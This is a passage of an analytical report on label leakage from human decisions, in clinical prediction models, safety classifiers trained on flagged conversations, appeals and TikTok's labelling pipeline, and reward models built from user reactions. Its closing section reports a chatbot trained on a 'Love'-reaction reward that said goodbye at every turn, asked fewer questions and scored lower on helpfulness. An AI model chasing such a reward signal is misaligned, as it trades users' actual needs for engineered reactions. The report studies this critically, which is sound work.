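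The comparison is loose. The published model was tuned to two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, while the billing model could use data only up to midnight, even for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. Both differences probably hurt the billing model's performance. But some of the information it used did not reflect a doctor's suspicion. Age predicts death regardless of what a doctor thinks, and models given only demographic and admission details already captured most of the signal.

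The result shows that a model can predict death very well without any measurements of the patient's body, though it doesn't prove that the full-record model relied on clinicians' decisions, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a minimum that a model should exceed before anyone claims it can guide clinicians. The improvement should come from something other than the clinicians' own actions.

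They also describe how a model that depends on those actions could mislead a doctor. She orders a test because she suspects a condition with a poor prognosis. The result is normal and she rules the condition out, but the model may still report a high risk because she ordered the test. She may then depart from her usual practice to find out why, and any further tests she orders give the model new evidence of suspicion.

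A safety team could run the same check by training a model only on each conversation's metadata, such as when staff opened it, how many people read it, how long the company kept it, and which queue or dataset it came from. If that model predicts the labels well, the team should find out whether any of this information also shows up in the text its real classifier receives.

### A test set matched on the process

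Researchers can drop the columns of billing data that contain these traces, but removing the traces from images is much harder. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. One model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Others, using the same images, identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and whether the order was marked as a priority with an AUC of 0.79, about as well as the first model detected fractures.

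The scanner is one likely source of this leakage. If doctors send patients with suspected fractures to a particular machine, anything in the image that identifies the machine is also a sign of their suspicion. Hospital-process variables known when the X-ray was taken, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image did. Combining the image with these variables did not improve the prediction.

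To find out what the image model was using, the researchers kept the 207 test images with fractures and varied the fracture-free images used for comparison. The AUC was 0.77 when they chose the fracture-free images at random and 0.76 when they matched patients on age and sex. Matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls as well lowered it to 0.67. When they also matched on the hospital-process variables, it fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than chance. Balancing the test set only by age and sex would therefore not have revealed the problem.

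Matching may also make the task harder for a model that does use the bone itself. The comparison images now come from patients whom the hospital handled like fracture patients, and their hips may be harder to tell from broken ones. But matching doesn't always lower accuracy. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the procedure on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less demanding, and some traces may have stayed unbalanced.

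The two models differed in several ways that could explain the result. The Australian team first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which removes the edges of the image, where signs of the scanner can appear. They kept the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while the New York team shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299, which may have blurred the fractures. The Australian team also had about twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures and more carefully checked labels. The New York set had only 572 images with fractures, and Badgeley and colleagues suggest that this shortage may have made the model rely on the correlated variables. If so, having few harmful examples could also make a safety classifier more prone to triage leakage.

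To match conversations, the team would pair each harmful example with a harmless one that arrived through the same queue in the same month, with the same priority and about the same number of reviewers. The team can match only on what it has logged. It also needs enough harmless conversations that staff treated as seriously as the harmful ones, and there may be few of these if staff are good at telling the two apart.

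### When the doctor's action is part of the label

In research on sepsis, the traces are in the labels as well as the inputs. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use models meant to warn of it in advance.

Researchers still debate how to define sepsis, but a common definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ function to worsen by at least two points on a standard scale at around the time of a suspected infection. Hospital records do not state when a doctor began to suspect an infection, so researchers infer it from what the doctor ordered. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) required a culture (a laboratory's attempt to grow microbes from a sample of body fluid) and at least two doses of antibiotics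 at around the same time.

Let A be 1 if a doctor ordered the culture and the antibiotics, and D be 1 if the patient's organ function worsened. The label is A × D. Like the product V × Y for unchecked conversations, it is 0 whenever nobody acted, so a patient with sepsis whom no doctor treats for infection is labeled as not having it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The label can also be wrongly 1 if a doctor gives antibiotics as a precaution to someone whose organs are failing for another reason.

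A model that takes antibiotic orders as input therefore has part of the answer. The original sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software for many American hospitals, used antibiotics as a predictor. An alert can also help to make its own prediction correct, because it may prompt a cautious doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and a patient whose organ function has worsened then meets the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the rate of sepsis did not change when four health systems introduced Epic's updated model. But those health systems had used the original model's alerts until then, so the check can only show that replacing one set of alerts with another made no difference.

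The exact wording of a definition also matters. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compared several versions of the Sepsis-3 rules for dating the onset of sepsis. Depending on the version and the time window, between 737 and 1,861 intensive care admissions were available for training, and the models' measured accuracy changed markedly.

### Predictions cut off before the doctor acts

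A warning is most useful when it comes before the doctor notices the problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's original model by discarding every prediction it made after clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a measurement of lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis, as signs of suspicion. Their data covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

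| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of clinicians' suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis is harder to predict early in a stay, when there is less information about the patient, so some of this drop is not due to leakage. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell between the last two stages, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the difficulty of early prediction may account for more than half of that drop.

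The scoring method may also have contributed, because the researchers used the highest prediction before the cut-off in each stay. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within 5 hours of admission, while stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours and had no onset to serve as a cut-off. A longer run of predictions is more likely to include a high one, which could help explain an AUC below 0.5. Anyone who uses this test should cut the negative cases at a comparable point.

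Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, measured the original model's warning time in two Houston emergency departments. Among 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts came after the onset. They measured from the onset of sepsis, not from the doctor's first order. Doctors often act before the onset, so the alerts may have come even later relative to the doctors' own suspicions.

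Epic released an updated model in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, while more than 100 still had the original. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, counting predictions first up to the onset of sepsis and then only up to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture:

| Health system | AUC before onset | AUC before first order | Median warning before onset | Median warning before first order |
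|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

These warning times are not directly comparable with the zero minutes in Houston. Wong and colleagues counted only patients whom the model had correctly flagged, and they excluded predictions made after onset, so late alerts could not lower the median. The improvement is still probably real, because the original model did worse at all four health systems, both before onset and before the first order. At Michigan, where the original model's AUC had been 0.47 before clinicians acted, the updated model reached 0.80, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Most alerts were still false. With thresholds set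 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

A cut-off removes only the actions on the researchers' list. A complete blood count exists only if somebody orders it, but that order was not on the list. The updated model does not give reliable predictions in the first hour of a visit without a blood count. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10 to 30% of sepsis cases because they met the definition of sepsis in that hour without one. Blood counts are often routine in emergency departments, so this trace is probably weak. Still, a prediction made "before the clinician acted" may come after a clinician has begun to investigate.

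Another evaluation of the updated model gave a more mixed result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. Clinicians did not see the scores, so alerts could not influence the labels. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition based on the one American hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 for one public-health officials use for surveillance. Cutting off predictions at the order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics lowered the AUC slightly for the quality-reporting definition and not at all for the other two. But cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered the AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. The paper's discussion nevertheless reports no significant degradation under any definition.

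For Sepsis-3, the reassuring part of this result is weak evidence. Dutta and colleagues date the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so a prediction made before onset already precedes those orders. Excluding predictions made after the orders should therefore remove few or none. The lactate order plays no part in dating the onset, so excluding predictions made after it is a more informative test, and accuracy fell substantially in that test.

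Leakage may not explain the whole fall in AUC. A second measure, which summarises precision across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 after the lactate cut-off. It tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients, so the cut-off probably changed the mix of patients as well as the predictions. If many patients who never had a lactate test dropped out of the analysis, those who remained would have been sicker and harder to tell apart, which would also lower the AUC.

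When studies measure warning time from different events, their results can't establish how much warning doctors get. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a systematic review, found a pooled AUC of 0.926 in 22 studies that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead. But some studies counted back from the onset of sepsis and others from its clinical confirmation. A prediction made four hours before confirmation could easily come after a doctor has ordered the tests that confirm it.

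If nobody logged when a human first became suspicious, researchers can leave a fixed gap between the input data and the recorded outcome. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a model on the blood tests of 3,905 cancer patients to predict which complications doctors would record in the next two years. Blood tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that led to it, so the researchers repeated the evaluation, excluding complications recorded within 30, 60, 90 or 180 days of the last blood test in the input.

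With a gap of 90 days, the AUC for death from any cause stayed at about 0.70. The AUCs for the other seven groups of complications fell by between 0.03 and 0.06 but stayed above chance. Much of the model's accuracy therefore does not come from last-minute investigations. But longer gaps leave fewer cases to test on, and a gap of any length may fail to remove the effects of a concern a doctor has had for years.

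A team with chat logs could use either method. It could cut each harmful conversation just before the first warning, flag or intervention and score only what came earlier. It would then have to cut the harmless conversations to similar lengths, or the model might learn to tell the two groups apart by length.

### When the trace is worth using

There is a good argument for leaving these traces in. Agniel and colleagues write that the effects of hospital processes should not be treated as noise, because they carry information about patients. A blood test at 4 am, for example, is a bad sign. Doctors notice things that never reach the record, and a model that ignores their decisions loses the only evidence of what they noticed. For some purposes, it doesn't matter where the evidence comes from. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that a hospital could use a model trained on bills to plan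 its staffing, because the doctors' judgment helps an administrator estimate how ill the current patients are.

The argument holds if the same people will still act before the model makes its prediction, and in much the same way. In the staffing example, doctors have already examined the patients and ordered tests by then. An early-warning model for sepsis is different, because it is meant to raise an alarm before anyone has ordered anything. A safety classifier is also different if it is meant to replace the reviewers whose decisions left traces in its training data. Once the reviewers are gone, nobody will mark conversations as urgent, and the model will lose one of its best predictors.

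Even if the same people stay, their habits may change. Doctors who trust a model may wait for its alert before ordering a test, which removes the signal the alert depended on. Habits also vary between places, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest this is one reason hospitals often have to retrain models that worked elsewhere. The same action can mean different things even within one hospital. Their general model predicted the outcomes of heart-attack patients less well than a model trained only on such patients.

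A prediction can also mislead someone who already knows what the trace reveals. Suppose a reviewer sees the banner on a flagged conversation and correctly estimates a 10.8% chance of harm. A model that has used only the banner then classifies the conversation as suspicious, and the reviewer mistakes this for independent evidence. The reviewer multiplies the odds by 12 a second time and wrongly raises the estimate to 59%.

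Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake with their X-rays. They combined the image model's prediction with the patient's details as if the two were independent, and compared this with a single model that learned how they overlap. Treating them as independent gave an AUC of 0.84 instead of 0.86, a small but statistically significant loss. They conclude that a fully autonomous system can benefit from such variables, but a tool that gives a radiologist a separate opinion on the image should not use them without the radiologist's knowledge.

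Keeping the human's decisions separate from the content also lets us compare the two. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine one model that estimates a patient's risk from what the doctor did after a lung scan and another that estimates it from the scan alone. If the first estimate is low and the second is high, either the scan model is wrong or the doctor has missed something, and someone should look again. A safety team could compare its reviewers' decisions with a content classifier's output in the same way, but only if it had kept traces of those decisions out of the classifier's training text.

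## Classifiers trained on flagged content

When reviewers judge a flagged conversation, they decide what happens to the user and may also produce a label that trains the next filter. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), a survey of how platforms enforce their rules, describes a loop in which enforcement systems and users' reports supply the content that reviewers see, and the reviewers' labels train the models in those systems.

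The loop starts with whatever puts a conversation in the review queue. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists user reports as well as automated tools. Reports are much less useful for chatbots than for social networks. Thousands of people may see a hateful post, and any of them can report it, but usually only the user sees a chatbot conversation. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* invites people to report shared ChatGPT conversations, but a person planning a burglary is unlikely to share one. For most harmful conversations, the automated tools are probably the only way into the queue.

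Reviewers may also choose which flagged cases to judge. *Venire* (2024), which presents a tool for online community moderators, notes that moderators choose which cases in the queue to decide. A model trained on their decisions may do worse on the cases they tend to skip, and a test set taken from the same log will not show this weakness. The paper leaves measuring this effect to future work.

The company trains a new classifier on the labels, and the new classifier starts filling the queue. Checks on its accuracy often depend on the queue too. *QUEST* (2021), which simulates review queues, suggests sending reviewers a sample of the content that the classifiers identified. This measures precision but not how much the classifiers missed. The paper also cites a figure of about 95% for the share of hate speech that classifiers found before users reported it. From the wording, this figure seems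 to compare classifiers only with user reports. If so, it leaves out hateful posts that nobody noticed.

### Two rounds of retraining

The invented example can show how the loop affects a kind of harm that the first filter misses. The 100,000 conversations fall into four kinds: open requests for how to break into a house, ambiguous questions, requests disguised as worry about a neighbour, and harmless traffic. In this example, reviewers read only the flagged conversations and are always right, and the filter flags conversations at random within each kind.

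The next classifier is very crude. It learns what share of each kind of conversation is harmful, then flags every conversation of any kind whose harmful share is at least 10%. The last two columns show the shares it learns, first if the company trains it only on reviewed conversations, then if the company also includes unreviewed conversations and labels them all harmless.

| Kind | Conversations | Harmful | Flagged by first filter | Learned share, reviewed only | Learned share, unreviewed counted as harmless |
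|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1,500 | 600 (40%) | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Ambiguous | 800 | 200 (25%) | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Disguised | 800 | 200 (25%) | 0% | no labels | 0% |
| Everything else | 96,900 | 0 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Trained only on reviewed conversations, the second classifier flags every open or ambiguous request and catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. The first filter caught 600, so retraining helped. But the second classifier had no labels for disguised requests, and it does not flag them. If the next month's traffic is the same, reviewers will again see no disguised requests, and the third classifier will be no better than the second.

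If the company counts unreviewed conversations as harmless, the second classifier flags only open requests. It catches 600 harmful conversations, the same number as the first filter, but none of the 60 ambiguous ones that the first filter caught. The company would probably take this for progress, because precision has risen from 10.8% to 40% and reviewers have 1,500 conversations to read instead of 5,550. From then on, reviewers no longer see any ambiguous requests.

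Now suppose that users report 40 of the disguised requests and reviewers find 10 of them harmful. A classifier trained only on reviewed conversations learns that 25% of disguised requests are harmful, and it starts to flag all 800. If the company counts the other 760 as harmless, the same ten correct labels produce a learned share of 1.25%, and the classifier still flags none. Bluesky's moderation service missed most of the unsafe posts in a random sample, so treating unflagged posts there as safe would put many wrong labels into a training set.

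Real classifiers can generalise, so one trained on many open requests for burglary advice may recognise some disguised ones. A model that works from written rules may not need examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, for instance, classify content by whether it breaks a policy supplied to them. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such models are slow and costly to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its internal version assesses, so harmful content that the small classifiers miss may never reach the stronger model. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

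### What the companies say

Anthropic says in its notice on model training that it trains on conversations flagged for violating its Usage Policy, as well as on feedback and conversations from users who have opted in.

On child safety, OpenAI writes that human expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". If the company's labels for this kind of abuse also come only from flagged cases, they don't cover the cases its classifiers miss. On threats of violence, the company says that it improves its detection methods in response to observed usage, but it does not say whether its reviewers' verdicts become training labels. In its safety documentation for an image generator, OpenAI mentions new training for the safety classifier to address feedback it had collected. That description is too broad to show what data the company used.

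By default, Microsoft may have an AI model review flagged prompts in place of a person, and it does not use the prompts reviewed this way to train that model or other systems. This keeps the filter's mistakes from entering new training sets by that route, but it also means the prompts can't be used to improve any system. People may still review some cases that the automated review cannot settle.

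None of these documents reports what share of training examples came from flags, or compares a classifier trained on flagged conversations with one trained on a random sample. How much the loop harms these companies' classifiers is therefore unknown.

### How OpenAI chose conversations to label

OpenAI has published more about its moderation classifier, which developers can use to screen text and images. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company chose production data for an early version. It first drew a large random sample of traffic and scored it with the latest model. It then chose examples from that sample for labelling in three ways: at random, at random among those with high scores, and from those with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This is a form of active learning, in which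 a model helps choose the examples it will learn from.

The case for choosing suspicious examples is strong because harmful ones are rare. Only 3.4% of the randomly chosen examples had any undesired label, compared with about 40% of those that active learning chose. For hateful content with threats or calls for violence, the shares were 0.03% and 0.67%. At those rates, a batch of 2,000 would probably contain at most one such example if chosen randomly, and about 13 if chosen by active learning.

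Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling. They began with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, adding about 2,000 examples from production traffic each time. Active learning improved the classifier more in every category when tested on about 5,500 other production examples.

This experiment is the closest any of these companies comes to measuring the effect of selection, and the selected examples produced the better classifier. Unlike a queue of flagged conversations, the method chose some examples at random, so even a conversation that the model confidently scored as harmless had some chance of getting a label. The experiment did not include a classifier trained only on high-scoring examples, so it cannot show how much the random part contributed.

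The same paper uses a weaker method to check the quality of labels. The researchers learned little from random checks, because nearly all the examples were harmless and annotators labelled those correctly. So for each category they checked 10 examples that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the model gave a probability above 50% of being undesired. They write that the second 10 give an estimate of recall. This estimate will tend to be too high, because harmful examples that both the annotator and the model missed cannot appear in either group. The method may still be a good way to find annotators who need more training, which was one of its purposes.

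OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a similar loop for the current classifier, which combines production data stripped of identifying details, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples. It refers readers to the 2022 paper for details but does not report how much of the production data the company chose at random.

### Datasets built from keywords

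Researchers without access to a company's traffic often have to search for abuse, for example by collecting posts that contain a slur or concern a heated topic. This yields far more abusive posts than a random sample would, but it excludes abusive posts that lack the search terms. If the harmless examples come from somewhere else, the topic alone may predict the label.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer found in *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019) that classifiers' scores on popular datasets were much lower under more realistic conditions. They also found that bias in the datasets was most noticeable when the data were collected by focused sampling rather than at random.

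OpenAI had related problems when it trained on public datasets. Its classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol. Markov and colleagues think this happened because many of the hateful examples came from academic datasets that contained only short tweets. The symbol indicated an example's source, as the scanner did in the hip X-rays. Early models could also label the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful even when it appeared alone. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were undesired.

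The researchers looked for such faults by deleting words from training examples as long as the model's score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments seemed unsafe, so the model was usually responding to the right words, which is reassuring for obvious slurs. But the model needed very little of the text, and a threat that depends on the whole conversation might not contain any such fragment.

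To fix this, the team added examples that break the link between a word and the label. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with the names of demographic groups to make hateful examples, and with objects such as a black blanket to make safe ones. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the classifier's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Also adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the production examples raised the score from 0.086 to 0.621. Synthetic examples can repair a fault that somebody has noticed, but production data seem to have helped much more.

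A later test provides similar but inconclusive evidence. *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, compared two classifiers on HateXplain, a dataset of social media comments. A classifier designed for that dataset identified most of the hate speech, while Google's Perspective API, which researchers often use without adapting it, missed most of it. Both made more errors on hate speech aimed at some ethnic groups than at others.

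Ofcom's result shows that a classifier can fail badly on data unlike its training data, but keyword sampling is only one possible reason. The two classifiers may have been trained on different definitions of hate, and the one trained on similar data could have benefited from quirks in how that data was collected. Ofcom did not test the effect of keyword sampling directly. To do so, it would have had to train the same model separately on keyword-sampled posts and on random ones, with annotators using the same rules for both, and compare the results on a fresh random sample.

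### What appeals can correct

*CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, proposes adding appeals and moderators' feedback to the training of later versions. Appeals are only a partial way out of the loop. The user, not the filter, decides to start one, and it can correct a wrongful punishment, but users whose violations were missed have no reason to complain.

Suppose the company in the invented example acts on its filter's flags without review. It wrongly punishes the users in 4,950 harmless conversations. If a tenth of them appeal and win, 495 labels change from harmful to harmless. The 400 harmful conversations that the filter missed stay labelled harmless. All the corrections therefore push the next classifier towards flagging less. Its false alarms will probably fall, but it may also miss more harmful conversations that resemble the ones in the appeals.

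On a social network, reports from other users can partly balance this. A chatbot company gets few such reports, so appeals are likely to have more influence there.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows how little appeals reveal about the total number of errors. In the first half of 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 10.6% of appeals succeeded, and the same error rate across all bans would mean about 1.2 million wrongful bans. But there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and the people who appealed may have been much more likely to be innocent than the rest. Someone running hundreds of fake accounts may open more instead of appealing. An innocent user, though, may also not bother to appeal, or may not know how.

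*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that a platform should use appeals to set a lower bound on its errors, not to estimate them, because only an estimate requires the people who appeal to resemble those who don't. Anthropic's 42,000 successful appeals imply at least about 42,000 wrongful bans, or roughly 0.4% of the total, although some of the appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. The true number could be far higher. Even this minimum depends on the company's own judgment, since the second reviewer applies the same policy and has much the same training as the first.

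Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, a success rate of 3.3%. The rate then tripled, perhaps because the company made more mistakes, became more willing to admit them, or made it easier for innocent users to appeal.

The number of appeals does not bound the amount of missed harm, and Anthropic's report gives no figure for missed harm. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that the only practical way to estimate how many violations remain on a platform is to sample and label content that is still visible. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that does this daily.

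### TikTok's labelling pipeline

TikTok's pipeline for short videos includes both appeals and human review of some videos that a model has classified as harmless with high confidence. Most of these loops lack that kind of review.

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* describes small, fast models that run on the platform and detect problems such as clickbait and sexually suggestive content, and a larger offline model that produces labels to train the small ones. TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day. It also uses the labels to measure how common each problem is, but does not remove or restrict a video based on these labels alone.

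Before automation, one annotator labeled each possible clickbait video, and quality-control staff rechecked a random sample. Now the model labels each video first, and a person reviews it only if the model's score falls between two thresholds. If the person's label matches the model's, it stands. Otherwise, a second person chooses between the two labels.

Sexually suggestive content is harder to judge, so two annotators used to label each video independently, and a third settled disagreements. The model has replaced one of the first two annotators, and it cannot outvote people by itself. TikTok considered adding more models but found that a second one usually repeated the first one's label, so its vote added little.

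TikTok sets the thresholds so that the model labels as many videos as possible while overall quality stays at least as good as with human annotators alone. This has reduced human work by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. For sexually suggestive content, human annotators had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 73.0%, and the best automated labeller reached 81.3%. In a test set of 1,515 videos, about half of which broke the rules, that labeller still missed a quarter of the violations.

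Quality-control staff check automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human ones. This is the most valuable part of the design because the sample includes videos with very low scores, so staff may catch a violation that the model confidently labelled harmless. They could not do this if they saw only flagged videos. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in a system that classifies a new post by its resemblance to past cases. Moderators check a sample of the logged cases, and if they disagree too often with the recorded labels in a batch, that batch stays out of the library until somebody corrects it.

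Staff who recheck a small sample can easily miss the significance of a rare kind of error. TikTok's labeller gets 16 frames from each video and a transcript of any speech, but no other audio. The paper reports that the labeller fails on sexual sounds and on fast movements that fall between frames. Suppose the pipeline accepts 100,000 videos a day as harmless, that 100 of them contain a violation only in the sound, and that staff recheck 1%. They will check 1,000 videos a day and find about one of these violations. The error rate they report will look low, at 0.1%, but about 99 wrong labels a day will train the small models to accept such videos. To stop this, someone has to notice that the few errors staff find have the same cause.

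TikTok's researchers found this fault and say such cases are relatively rare. They plan to give the model tools for understanding sound. The quality checks are less likely to expose mistakes that the staff themselves make, since staff and model follow the same guidelines. The checks also don't cover videos that never enter the pipeline. The paper does not explain how TikTok chooses its 200,000 videos a day or what share of the accepted labels staff recheck. About a tenth of the videos used to train one of the labellers were violations. If violations are much rarer than that on the platform, some earlier step selected for them.

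Appeals in this pipeline have the usual bias towards wrongful restrictions, which are also a real problem. When TikTok's researchers compared the five largest language groups in their test set, F1 scores for sexually suggestive content ranged from 72.4% to 79.1%. In the lowest-scoring group, the labeller wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos, against a comparison figure of 8.6%. Appeals will help to correct this only if creators in that group know how to appeal and think it is worth the trouble. The researchers want a broader audit before they let the model label a larger share of videos without a person.

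## Reward data from escalated and rated conversations

Users' reactions can change how a chatbot answers as well as what a filter blocks, because a company can use them to train the reward model that scores the chatbot's answers. The reward model learns from answers labeled good or bad, and the company can pay annotators for these labels or take them from live conversations. An answer counts as good if the user copies it or gives it a thumbs-up, and as bad if it leads to a thumbs-down, a complaint or an escalation to staff. A language model can also search chat logs for replies in which users praise or correct the chatbot.

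Most answers get no rating or complaint, and a silent user may have been content or unhappy. If a company labels copied answers good and all others bad, it will mislabel every answer that somebody liked but did not copy. Labeling answers bad only when someone complains will mislabel every bad answer that drew no complaint.

### Four groups, one of them visible

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give a formal account of this, with copying as their example. Let Y* be 1 if the user likes the answer and T be 1 if the user is inclined to respond. (In earlier sections T was a filter's result; here it is the user's decision.) The company sees only

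Y = Y* × T

which is 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 otherwise. The product has the same form as V × Y, the label that treats unchecked conversations as harmless.

| Group | Liked the answer (Y*) | Inclined to respond (T) | Copied it (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

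Only the positive and active group is visible in the log, and the other three look identical. The same table describes escalations if Y* means the answer was harmful.

Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data: some positive examples have a label, and everything else is a mixture of positives and negatives. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) credits Elkan and Noto with formalising the usual assumption, which is that every positive example has the same chance c of getting a label. In that case

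P(Y = 1 | X) = c × P(Y* = 1 | X)

A model trained to predict the visible label then gives scores that are all too low by the same factor. It still ranks answers correctly, and dividing the scores by c gives the correct probabilities.

This assumption often fails. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, points out that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on the severity of their symptoms and their socioeconomic status. Wang and colleagues note that chatbot users may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoy it. The constant c then becomes e(X), a probability that varies with the content, and a model trained on the visible label can't distinguish answers people like from answers they respond to. According to the survey, a learner can correct for this if the labelling process is understood, but otherwise needs further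 assumptions. If labelling also depends on unrecorded variables, *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) treats the problem as unsolvable until those variables become available.

### Two topics with the same rate of harm

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about medication and 10,000 about exercise, and 5% of each are harmful. Users recognise medication errors more easily, so they escalate 40% of the harmful medication answers but only 4% of the harmful exercise answers. They never escalate a harmless answer.

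| | Medication | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Harmful and escalated | 200 | 20 |
| Harmful but not escalated | 300 | 480 |
| Learned harm rate, if silence counts as harmless | 2% | 0.2% |
| Learned harm rate, corrected with one escalation rate for both topics | 9.1% | 0.9% |

A reward model that treats unescalated answers as harmless learns that medication answers are ten times as dangerous as exercise answers. Selection made rudeness look safe in the earlier example of rude users, but here it makes an ordinary topic look dangerous. The usual correction would not fix this. Even if the company knew that users escalate 220 of the 1,000 harmful answers, dividing both topics' rates by 22% would correct the average but leave the ratio at ten to one. Dividing by the share of harmful answers that users escalate in each topic, 40% for medication and 4% for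 exercise, would give 5% for both, but the log doesn't contain those shares.

The penalty does little damage if every candidate answer to a prompt is about medication, because all the scores fall together. It matters when only some of them are. If a user asks about back pain, one candidate may suggest a painkiller and another may suggest stretches. Both are equally likely to be harmful, but the reward model gives the stretches a higher score, and over many such prompts the chatbot learns to avoid mentioning medication.

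### Hearts as labels

Meta has trained a reward model on data in which no reaction from the user is a negative label. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can add to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. They labelled those messages 1 and all the others 0, and assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts.

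Users gave hearts disproportionately in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. They also tended to leave one when saying goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. A farewell probably does more to prompt a satisfied user to react (T in Wang and colleagues' terms) than to satisfy the user (Y*). A reward model trained on the product of T and Y* rewards both.

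Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none. Its helpfulness score was 16% lower, and 2.8% of its messages contained "bye", compared with 0.72%. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Some of the extra hearts may therefore reflect users reacting more often rather than being more satisfied.

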